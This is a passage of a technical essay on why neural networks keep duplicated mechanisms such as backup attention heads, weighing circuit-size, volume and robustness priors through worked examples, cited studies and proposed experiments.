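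This ceiling could rule out a solution without copies. At depth 3, a single path has a curvature of 3 and two equal paths have a curvature of 2.38. With a learning rate of 0.8, the ceiling is 2.5, so training can settle at the pair but not at the single path. The ceiling doesn't push training from two paths to eight, because both are stable.

In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models train near such a limit. They examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation, corrected for its downward-curving directions, and simulated training at a range of learning rates. They classified a model as at the edge if the simulation diverged at a learning rate only slightly above the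 one used in training.

Many checkpoints were at the curvature limit, but training stayed below it when batches were small and moved away from it after a sufficiently large cut in the learning rate. Most language models finish training at a low learning rate, so the pressure towards low curvature is probably weakest just before researchers examine them for backup heads. The optimiser in these runs, AdamW, rescales each weight's step, so the limit applies to the rescaled curvature rather than the ordinary Hessian.

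### Dropout spreads a job over several units

Dropout rewards copies more directly. Suppose a hidden unit contributes c to the output. Dropout deletes it with probability p and otherwise multiplies its contribution by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the average at c. The contribution then has variance c² × p/(1 − p). Because dropout deletes units independently, their variances add up, and under squared error the average loss rises by

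p/(1 − p) × Σ c²

If k units each contribute 1/k, the sum of their squared contributions is 1/k. Dropout with p = 0.5 therefore adds 1 to the loss when one unit makes the whole contribution, but only 1/8 when eight units share it equally.

Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, studied linear networks with one hidden layer. They proved that at every global optimum, all hidden units have the same influence, measured as the product of the sizes of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights. They also proved that dropout favours low-rank functions, which depend on few independent features of the input. Dropout therefore promotes simpler functions while spreading the computation more evenly across units.

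A network with two hidden units shows both effects at once. Suppose the target consists of two independent features with strengths 1 and 0.2. Without dropout, the network can learn both exactly. With p = 0.5, the best strengths a and b minimise

(1 − a)² + (0.2 − b)² + ½(a + b)²

The solution is a = 2/3 and b = 0. Both units compute the stronger feature, each supplying 1/3, and the network never learns the weaker one. It would give up part of the duplication to learn the second feature only if that feature's strength were greater than 1/3. In this network, dropout produces both a copy and a simpler function, so the copy is not evidence against a preference for simple functions.

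The copy also does not satisfy step 3 of the argument from duplication, which requires that it not improve the fit. It lowers the average loss under dropout, which is the loss that training minimises. It looks like surplus only when the loss is measured with dropout off.

Mianjy and colleagues trained linear networks with 20 and 80 hidden units, using dropout rates of about 9%, 33% and 50%. The units became equally influential in every case, and did so sooner at higher dropout rates. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, found related behaviour in non-linear networks, where dropout made the incoming weights of hidden neurons condense onto a few directions and led to flatter minima than standard gradient descent.

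This is harder to extend to backup heads. An attention head in GPT-2 small outputs 64 numbers. If dropout deleted each one independently with probability 0.1, the chance of deleting all 64 together would be 10^−64, so training would almost never delete a whole head's output. Self-repair also arose without dropout in the Chinchilla-family and Pythia models.

### Weight decay opposes copies in deep paths but aligns units

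Weight decay penalises the squared norm of the weights, which is L × k^(1 − 2/L) in the parallel-path network with depth L and k copies. At depth 2 this penalty is the same for any number of copies, but at greater depths it grows with k, so weight decay favours fewer copies.

At depth 1 the squared norm falls as 1/k, so weight decay favours copies. This case resembles a final layer that reads from fixed features, where splitting one large weight into many small ones reduces the squared norm. It may help explain why the wide image network that Doimo and colleagues studied developed interchangeable groups of neurons only with weight decay.

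Weight decay and label noise pull in opposite directions at depth 3. Let c be the strength of the penalty on the trace and w the strength of the penalty on the squared norm. With the slope held at 1, the total for k equal paths is

3c × k^(−1/3) + 3w × k^(1/3)

This is smallest at k = (c/w)^(3/2). If c is four times w, eight paths are best, and if c is no greater than w, one path is best. Since c is proportional to the learning rate and inversely proportional to the batch size, doubling the batch size should reduce the best number of copies by a factor of about 2.8. At least in this toy network, the number of copies depends on settings unrelated to the task.

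Even where exact copies leave the weight decay penalty unchanged, weight decay can create them by penalising units that differ. Suppose two linear units with balanced weights must together supply a response of size 1 in one direction. If both point in that direction, their total squared norm is 2, the same as for a single unit. If they point 60 degrees to either side of it, each must have size 1 to produce the same sum, and their total squared norm is 4. Weight decay therefore pushes the two units towards the same direction.

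Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity*, showed that SGD may then be unable to separate such units when a new task requires it. Their network has two ReLU units and a two-dimensional input. The first task depends on one direction, so a single unit is enough. On the second task, a pair of aligned units has an error of at least 0.59, compared with less than 0.27 for a pair that point in opposite directions.

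During the first task, weight decay shrinks the angle δ between the units exponentially. Gradient flow, which follows the exact average gradient in infinitely small steps, still separates them on the second task after a delay of about 8.5% of the time spent on the first. SGD learns only from sampled examples, and only those that activate one unit but not the other push the units apart. These make up a fraction δ/π of inputs. On all other inputs, both units receive the same update and weight decay keeps shrinking the angle.

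The expected number of useful examples in the whole second task is about bδ/(πwη), where b is the batch size, δ the angle, w the weight decay and η the learning rate. With b = 16, δ = 0.00001 radians, w = 0.05 and η = 0.001, this is about one. Weight decay would take roughly 230,000 steps to shrink the angle from 1 radian to that size. Zhao and colleagues proved that, after enough training on the first task, SGD is very likely to stay stuck for a time that grows exponentially with 1/η.

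These copies persist even though they make the fit much worse. A duplicated mechanism in a trained network might similarly be left over from an earlier stage of training, which would make it weak evidence of what the effective prior favours at the end of training. However, this result comes from an extremely small network and depends on the sharp boundary of the ReLU. With a smooth activation function, the two units would give slightly different outputs on nearly every input.

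### Modular addition uses many frequencies where one would do

Networks trained on modular addition appear to be a counterexample to the idea that weight decay opposes duplication. The task is to compute a + b and give the remainder after dividing by n, as on a clock with n hours. Trained networks represent the numbers as waves, and the score for a candidate answer c is a sum of terms of the form

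cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n)

where f is a whole number called the frequency. If n is prime, each term is largest at the right answer, so a single frequency is enough. Yet networks usually learn several, and some learn all of them.

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, explained this through the margin, the smallest gap on any example between the score of the right answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong one. Scaling up the weights increases any margin, so they compared networks with the same weight norm. With a very weak penalty on the norm, the best solution under the usual classification loss approaches the one with the largest margin. They proved that, for a prime n and at least 4(n − 1) hidden neurons, every network with the largest possible margin uses all (n − 1)/2 frequencies.

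The advantage of several frequencies is easy to calculate for n = 31. The table keeps the combined strength of all the waves at 1 and gives the gap between the right answer and the best wrong one:

| Frequencies in use | Margin |
|---|---|
| One | 0.02 |
| Two copies of the same one | 0.02 |
| Two different ones (1 and 6) | 0.25 |
| All 15 | 1.03 |

With one frequency, the closest wrong answer scores almost as high as the right one. Adding a copy doesn't help, because it has the same near miss. A different frequency has different near misses, so adding the two together separates the right answer from both sets. The frequencies are therefore parts of one solution with a larger margin, which lowers the classification loss.

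The choice of norm supports this reading. Morwani and colleagues used quadratic neurons, whose output grows as the cube of their weights, and a norm that sums the cubed size of each neuron's weights. Under that norm, splitting a neuron into copies is neutral, as it is for ordinary weight decay at depth 2, so the theorem's bias toward many frequencies does not come from a bias toward copies. For ReLU neurons with ordinary weight decay, they had experiments but no proof, and each neuron concentrated only approximately on one frequency.

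Fewer frequencies can be enough. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proves that a number of random frequencies proportional to log n gives a good margin. For n = 59, the paper's formula implies that five frequencies are enough for a 90% chance that the margin exceeds a tenth of the right answer's score, and nine are enough for an n a hundred times larger. Single-frequency networks appeared rarely in the experiments, and only at extreme training settings.

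McCracken and colleagues also found that the number of frequencies a network learns depends on its architecture. Networks with one hidden layer and a separate input for each number learned every frequency. Adding a second hidden layer, or a trainable layer that encodes the inputs, cut this to a handful. They do not know why, but the parallel-path formula suggests a possible reason. An extra layer of weights takes each path from depth 2, where adding paths leaves the weight decay penalty unchanged, to depth 3, where it increases the penalty. Training would then stop adding frequencies once the margin was good enough.

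*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares networks trained with different learning rules on the same task, with n = 31, by keeping or removing their strongest frequencies. One rule spread the network's dependence over more frequencies than the reference rule did, but with both rules the waves alone classified every unseen pair correctly.

True duplication is more likely among neurons that share a frequency. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes how each neuron's output is biased by its frequency and phase (the position of its wave's peaks). These errors cancel when the outputs are added, but only if each frequency has neurons at several phases. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), however, a network with 1,024 neurons learned addition modulo 15 and spread its neurons almost evenly over the seven available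 frequencies. It had about 146 neurons per frequency, whereas the construction by Morwani and colleagues, for quadratic neurons and prime n, needs about eight. Most of the 146 are probably surplus, and under a norm that stays the same when a neuron is split, nothing would remove them.

### Longer pretraining makes language models more sensitive

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. For noise of a given size, the damage to the models' predictions increased steadily with the length of pretraining. If training steadily favoured robustness to weight changes, the damage should have decreased instead.

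Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. The original models kept improving with more data, but beyond some point their growing sensitivity outweighed the improvement, so the modified models got worse. In the main experiments, the learning rate always fell to zero by the end of pretraining, so differences in the final learning rate can't explain the trend.

Something similar happened in a larger model, OLMo-1B. After instruction tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on a test of its responses than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Springer and colleagues did not see this decline in OLMo-7B, which was also pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Three trillion tokens is roughly 3,000 per parameter for OLMo-1B and 430 for OLMo-7B, so OLMo-7B may have had more capacity left.

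The quantisation tests on the Pythia models come closest to a replication. Those models also needed finer rounding as training went on, which supports the general finding that longer training makes models more sensitive to errors in their weights. However, the tests used different models and a different disturbance, and they did not examine whether longer pretraining makes fine-tuning worse.

One explanation is that models use up their spare capacity. Springer and colleagues analysed a linear model that learns features one at a time, strongest first, and showed that its sensitivity must increase as it learns more of them. The learning rate may control when this happens. In a linear network analysed by Chen and colleagues, gradient noise prevents the learning of any feature whose strength is below ηζ²/2, where η is the learning rate and ζ is the strength of the noise. As the learning rate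 falls, weaker features pass this threshold and collapsed units can begin to learn them. The interchangeable groups of neurons in wide image networks also fit this explanation, since they were absent from networks that had not fully fitted ImageNet.

However, Springer and colleagues measured sensitivity, not the number of mechanisms. A model could become more sensitive because it turned its copies into new features, or because it added finely tuned features while keeping all its copies. One could distinguish these explanations by taking checkpoints from early and late in pretraining and repeating the ablations that reveal backup heads. If models do use up spare capacity, backups that do no other useful work should become rarer as training continues and disappear sooner in small models than in large ones trained on the same data.

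## Testing the claim that the effective prior is robustness

The models that Springer and colleagues trained became more sensitive to weight changes as pretraining continued, which counts against a general preference for robustness. They might still have become more robust to something else, so we can test the robustness thesis only if we specify which kind of disturbance it covers.

### Four kinds of robustness

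| Robustness to | What the experimenter disturbs | Measure (lower means more robust) |
|---|---|---|
| Small weight changes | every weight, with random noise | average rise in loss |
| Activation noise | the numbers passing between layers during a run | average change in the output |
| Loss of a component | one head or neuron, by deleting it | rise in loss |
| Input changes | one part of the input | how often the output changes |

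A network can have one kind of robustness and lack another. Suppose two separate mechanisms each compute the parity of the same 100 bits as +1 or −1, and a final unit outputs the sign of their sum. Deleting either mechanism leaves every answer correct, but flipping any input bit reverses the answer. If a network instead has a single mechanism that computes the majority of 100 bits, which is 1 when more than half of them are 1, flipping a random bit changes the answer only about 8% of the time, but the network can't compute majority once that mechanism is deleted.

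To explain duplicated mechanisms, the thesis needs four premises to hold for the same disturbance:

1. Training exposes the network to the disturbance, or otherwise favours solutions that tolerate it.
2. Copying a mechanism reduces the harm.
3. Copying is cheaper than other ways of reducing the harm.
4. The amount of duplication changes when the disturbance changes.

### What training exposes networks to

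Training meets the first premise for three of the four disturbances. Gradient noise and large steps keep moving the weights. Dropout and interference between features in superposition add noise to activations. Training text contains typos and paraphrases, and image training often includes altered pictures.

The exception is the loss of a whole component, which is what backup heads would protect against. Ordinary dropout almost never deletes an entire attention head, and many language models are trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent sometimes breaks components, which would cause such losses during training, but this is untested.

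Trained networks tolerate losing some of their parts. *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025) reports that pruning up to 40% of a transformer's positional-encoding layer barely changed the activations of later layers. But the pruning removed the smallest weights first, so a network without spare mechanisms could also pass the test.

### Parity and majority

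Parity and majority show that a function can be simple without being robust. Both have programs of a few lines and circuits whose size grows roughly in proportion to the number of bits. With 100 bits, a chain of 99 XOR gates computes parity, and no function that depends on all 100 bits can be computed with fewer two-input gates. Majority takes about 500 gates if the circuit adds up the bits and compares the total with 50. A prior that favours circuits with fewer two-input gates therefore can't favour majority over parity.

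The two functions respond very differently to input changes. Average sensitivity is the number of bits whose flip would change the output, averaged over all inputs. For parity it is always n, the number of bits. Majority is sensitive only near a tie. With 100 bits, 7.96% of inputs have exactly 50 ones, and flipping any of the 50 zeros changes the answer. Another 7.80% have 51 ones, and flipping any of those does. The average sensitivity is therefore

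0.0796 × 50 + 0.0780 × 51 ≈ 8

It grows only as the square root of n, so the chance that a random flip changes the majority shrinks as inputs get longer.

Transformers learn majority well but have persistent trouble with parity. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explained this by linking sensitivity to inputs with sensitivity to weights. They measured sharpness as the average squared change in the output when all the weights shift together by a small distance ρ in a random direction. For outputs of +1 or −1, they proved that

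sharpness ≥ average sensitivity / n − a small term

when n tends to infinity and then ρ tends to zero. The small term shrinks exponentially with the transformer's width, which must be more than 12 times the number of layers.

For parity, the bound approaches 1 in wide transformers. The squared change would be 1 if every output fell from ±1 to 0, so even a tiny shift in the weights ruins the answers on long enough inputs. For majority, the bound falls to zero, which allows flat solutions but doesn't prove that they exist.

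This happens because attention averages over positions, so one bit out of n changes the result by only about 1/n. Layer normalisation can amplify that change by dividing by the standard deviation of the activations. Strong amplification requires a standard deviation close to zero, so the activations at a position must be almost all equal. A small random shift in the weights makes them less equal, which removes most of the amplification.

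Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, ten times for each function and length. Among the runs that fitted their function, sharpness rose steadily with input length for parity, but for majority it was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose. In networks learning the parity of 25 bits, sharpness jumped just as the loss fell to zero.

They also trained transformers on part of the truth table of a random 10-bit function and let them fill in the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive than the originals, and new transformers fitted them at flatter minima. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) describes a similar result from Vasudeva and colleagues, who found that lower sensitivity went with better robustness and flatter minima for non-Boolean functions.

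The result depends on the choice of gates, which weakens the comparison as evidence against circuit size. A threshold gate outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs is large enough, much as a neuron does. A single threshold gate can compute majority but not parity, so a prior that favours circuits with fewer threshold gates would also favour majority.

Sharpness also depends on how the network computes the function. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to write out the parity of the first bit, the first two bits, and so on. Each step then depended only on the previous answer and the next bit, and sharpness stayed low even for inputs of about 300 bits.

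### From sharpness to volume

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, asked how much of weight space each function fills. They count a transformer as computing a function only if its output clears a fixed margin on every input of every length. Layer normalisation usually includes a small constant to prevent division by zero. They proved that, with this constant, no transformer can meet the standard for any function that keeps depending on its input as inputs get longer.

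Without the constant, they proved that almost every transformer of width D with L layers has at least

N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

inputs of N bits on which no single flip changes the answer, once N is large enough. Parity has no such inputs, so the weights that compute it have zero volume. The same is true of FIRST, the function that outputs its first bit, although FIRST needs no gates at all and has an average sensitivity of 1. A Bayesian posterior cannot give any weight to a set with zero prior volume, so an ideal Bayesian learner would never settle on either function exactly.

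The guarantee holds only when N is "large enough." For a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, the dimensions of LLaMA 7B, the exponent is about 59. N^59 exceeds the total number of N-bit strings until N passes about 530, so the guarantee can't apply to shorter inputs. Kövér and colleagues confirmed that, in practice, transformers reliably learn FIRST at moderate lengths.

They conjectured that majority fills a positive volume, because exponentially many inputs are far from a tie. One of their own lemmas appears to rule this out for sufficiently wide transformers. The lemma implies that, for any input chosen in advance, the probability that a random transformer responds to any single flip tends to zero as the input gets longer. A transformer that computes majority must respond to such a flip on every tied input. Applying the lemma to one tied input of each length therefore shows that majority has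 zero volume as well.

Exact correctness on every input is therefore too strict a standard to separate the two functions, but average error does. A slightly disturbed majority network may fail only near ties, while a disturbed parity network can fail everywhere. Exact ties make up about 8% of 100-bit inputs and 0.8% of 10,000-bit inputs. The evidence for a bias towards insensitive functions therefore rests mainly on Hahn and Rofin's averages and on experiments, including those of Kövér and colleagues, who found that the bias persists after training.

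None of this shows that training favours copies. Copying a mechanism doesn't change the function, so it doesn't change the average sensitivity or the bound on sharpness. For parity on long inputs, no number of copies can make the solution flat, so the second premise fails for weight changes. For majority, the theorem doesn't determine whether copies would help.

### Protection without copies

Even where copies reduce the harm, something else may do so at least as cheaply. Suppose noise of variance σ² hits the output of each hidden unit, and a single unit has incoming weight b and outgoing weight a. One remedy is to use k copies, each with incoming weight b and outgoing weight a/k. Another is to keep one unit but make its signal stronger, with incoming weight √k × b and outgoing weight a/√k. For linear units, and for ReLU units while they are active:

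| | Noise variance in the output | Squared weight norm |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | a²σ² | b² + a² |
| k copies | a²σ²/k | kb² + a²/k |
| One stronger unit | a²σ²/k | kb² + a²/k |

Copying a unit and strengthening its signal protect equally well against noise that does not grow with the signal, and they incur the same weight decay penalty, but strengthening the signal needs only one unit. A preference for robustness to this noise therefore gives no reason to choose copies. Copies do protect better against the deletion of whole units, because a stronger unit is just as easy to delete, and against dropout, because its noise grows with the signal.

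Flat parts of an activation function can also protect against noise. A proof in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) uses a feed-forward block whose slope is zero near the values it normally receives. Noise in the attention weights causes errors in the block's input, but these don't change its output unless they are large enough to switch a neuron on or off. The flat slope does not protect against noise in the block's own weights.

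Language models seem to damp activation noise in a related way. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations at an early layer and measured the change at the second-to-last layer. Small rotations had little effect in any of six models. The models were more sensitive to directions that probably represent features, such as the difference between "He ran home" and "She ran home", than to mixtures of two such directions.

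They summarised this difference with an exponent p, which is 2 if no direction is special. It was about 2.3 for the feature directions and about 2 for random ones. If two directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture of them needs a rotation whose sine is 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large to have the same effect as either direction alone. At p = 2.3 that is only about 5% larger, so by this measure the models are only slightly more sensitive to features than to mixtures.

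This pattern fits a theory of superposition in which layers must remove interference while preserving real features. Interference occurs in every run, so removing it lowers the ordinary training loss, and training should therefore favor this kind of error correction. However, the theory only requires layers to filter noise and does not require spare mechanisms.

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found more evidence of filtering in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. They inserted artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as natural ones. The layers at first treated the two differently, often shrinking the artificial activations where natural ones grow. After more layers, the artificial activations grew at closer to the natural rate, which suggests that the network was moving them towards regions that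 activations from ordinary text occupy. The effect came mainly from feed-forward layers, whereas the best-known backups are attention heads.

An activation that returns to a natural region can still produce the wrong answer. When Finlayson and colleagues pushed an activation at a single position in one Llama model into a region associated with refusals, the model refused a harmless request. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) reports that models can detect when an experimenter has disturbed their activations, except at very low noise levels, so the damping must also be incomplete.

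Finally, a learner can become more robust by computing a different function. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) considers transformers that are trained on inputs with random errors but must learn the rule for clean inputs. The best predictor for the noisy inputs is often less sensitive than the true rule. Across 3,200 random functions that each depend on only a few bits, transformers tended to recover the true rule less well when this gap in sensitivity was larger. Input noise can thus push training towards a less sensitive function rather than a more robust implementation of the true rule.

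### Duplication that appears with noise

The best evidence for the fourth premise comes from evolved networks. In *Noisy dynamical systems evolve error correcting codes and modularity*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2023) evolved small networks of nodes that each held a 0 or a 1. Each node updated from a few others by a fixed rule, and noise flipped each node with about 1% probability at each step. The networks had to compute the AND or the XOR of two bits and hold the answer for several steps. Mutation changed the rules and connections, and selection kept the networks with the fewest wrong answers.

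Of 150 randomly started populations, more than 80% reached an error rate below the rate at which noise flips a single node. The median error rate was almost ten times lower than that noise rate. Typical networks stored the answer in nearly all their nodes, so the states for 0 and 1 differed at almost every node. A typical AND network with eight nodes duplicated one bit across all eight, and a flipped node returned to its correct value within a step or two.

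The protection also extended to random changes in the networks' rules, which selection had not directly targeted. Networks with error correction survived three successive changes as often as networks without it survived one. McCourt and colleagues found that the share of fatal changes fell as the networks became better at correcting noise. The first premise could still hold for backup heads for a similar reason, if filtering everyday interference also makes a network tolerate the loss of a head, but nobody has shown that it does.

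Noise reorganised and removed parts as well as adding them. When the task consisted of two unrelated AND problems, networks evolved with noise split into two separate modules, while networks evolved without noise had no obvious structure. In a larger network that already computed a function of six bits, evolution under noise removed many unnecessary nodes. McCourt and colleagues suggest that noise penalises size because every extra node and connection is another place where errors can start or spread. If so, evolution under noise should keep parts that protect the output from errors and remove the rest.

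These networks were tiny, and they evolved by mutation rather than gradient descent. The result is also ambiguous, because selection measured their errors with the noise switched on. The duplicated storage therefore improved the fit, as copies do in networks trained with dropout, so it could be compatible with a minimal-circuit prior. Showing that the effective prior is robustness would require copies to appear when they do not improve the fit at all. The disturbance would then have to act through the volume of solutions or the path of training, rather than through the loss.

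### Other explanations for duplication

Copies can lower the loss by averaging out errors even if nothing disturbs the network. Suppose k mechanisms make independent errors of variance v. Their average has variance v/k, so adding one more reduces the squared error by v/(k(k + 1)). If the labels have noise of variance 1, the extra mechanism raises the log-likelihood of n examples by nv/(2k(k + 1)). Let v be 0.01, and suppose a minimal-circuit prior divides a network's probability by e^100 for every extra mechanism. The learner should then use one mechanism with 10,000 examples but seven with 1,000,000. If averaging explains the copies, more data should produce more of them, and removing any of them should raise the training loss.

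Copies may also be accidents of the starting weights. In the parallel-path linear network, suppose every weight on one path starts at 0.1 and every weight on another starts at 0.05. Gradient flow then leads to the following final shares of the work:

| Depth of each path | First path | Second path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

At depth 1, both weights receive the same gradient, so the difference between them never changes. Every split also has the same curvature, so an even split is no evidence of a preference for flatness. In deeper paths, larger weights grow faster, so the path with larger weights pulls ahead. At depth 3, a preference for flatness would instead favor an even split, which gives the flattest minimum. An even split there suggests that noise has rebalanced the paths. But in this linear model, removing one path does not increase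 the other's output, so accidental redundancy of this kind doesn't explain self-repair.

A third possibility is that training learns a crude mechanism early, adds a better one later and never removes the first. Comparing checkpoints could test this, because the spare mechanism should appear before the one it duplicates. Weight decay limits how long a useless mechanism can last. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay strength of 0.1, a weight that receives no gradient shrinks to about 5% of its size in 100,000 steps. A mechanism that stays strong for much longer under these settings must be receiving gradients, so it probably still affects the loss on some inputs.

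### Predictions that separate the theories

The three main candidates for the effective prior make different predictions about how many copies a network keeps at a given level of fit:

| Change | Circuit size | Volume | Robustness to component loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider network | Extra units stay idle | Extra units copy only where copying constrains the weights less than idling | More copies, since there is more room |
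| Dropout of whole components | More copies, once they lower the training loss enough | More copies, for the same reason | More copies, but some exist without dropout |
| Stronger weight decay | Few copies at any strength | Little change with enough data, because λ stays the same | Copies remain until the penalty outweighs the protection |
| Easier idling | No change | Fewer copies | No change |

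Dropout is a poor test by itself, because all three theories predict more copies. Making it easier for a unit to idle is a better test, because only the volume theory predicts a change.

The two-unit tanh network, in which the spare unit can copy the working one or be idle, allows an exact version of this test. A second version of the network multiplies each unit's output by a gate, max(0, g), where each unit has its own trainable number g. The gate adds no new functions, because rescaling the outgoing weight has the same effect as any positive gate value. But a unit with a negative g is off whatever its other weights are, so they no longer have to take particular values for the unit to be idle.

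Without gates, λ is 5/4 for the copy and 3/2 for the idle unit. With gates, the copy's λ is still 5/4 but the idle unit's falls to 1. The preferred arrangements are then:

| Theory | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit size | Idle | Idle |
| Volume | Copy | Idle |
| Robustness to component loss | Copy | Copy |

An experimenter would start half the runs of each version at the copied solution and half at the idle one, then train them all on noisy labels without deleting any units. Both groups should drift to the same arrangement if training favors one, but each should stay where it started if duplication only reflects how training began. Closed gates receive no gradient, so the experimenter would also have to reset them to a small positive value from time to time. Sampling from the exact Bayesian posterior would show whether there is enough data for the difference in λ to outweigh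 the constants.

The experimenter could then apply the same design to a small transformer with 16 attention heads and a task that one head can solve, such as copying a marked word. Squared error would be a better loss than cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding larger margins after every answer is right. The experimenter would train versions with and without gates, delete whole heads at rates of 0%, 5% and 10%, and compare networks that have the same loss when all heads are present. Gong and colleagues' conditional co-ablation method could then be used to find the backup heads.

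The runs in which training deletes no heads matter most. If backups appear in these runs with and without gates, don't depend on the starting weights and don't lower the training loss, that would favour robustness to component loss as the explanation. If backups disappear when gates are added, that would favour volume. If backups appear only when training deletes heads, protection against deletion can't explain the backup heads in language models trained without deletion.
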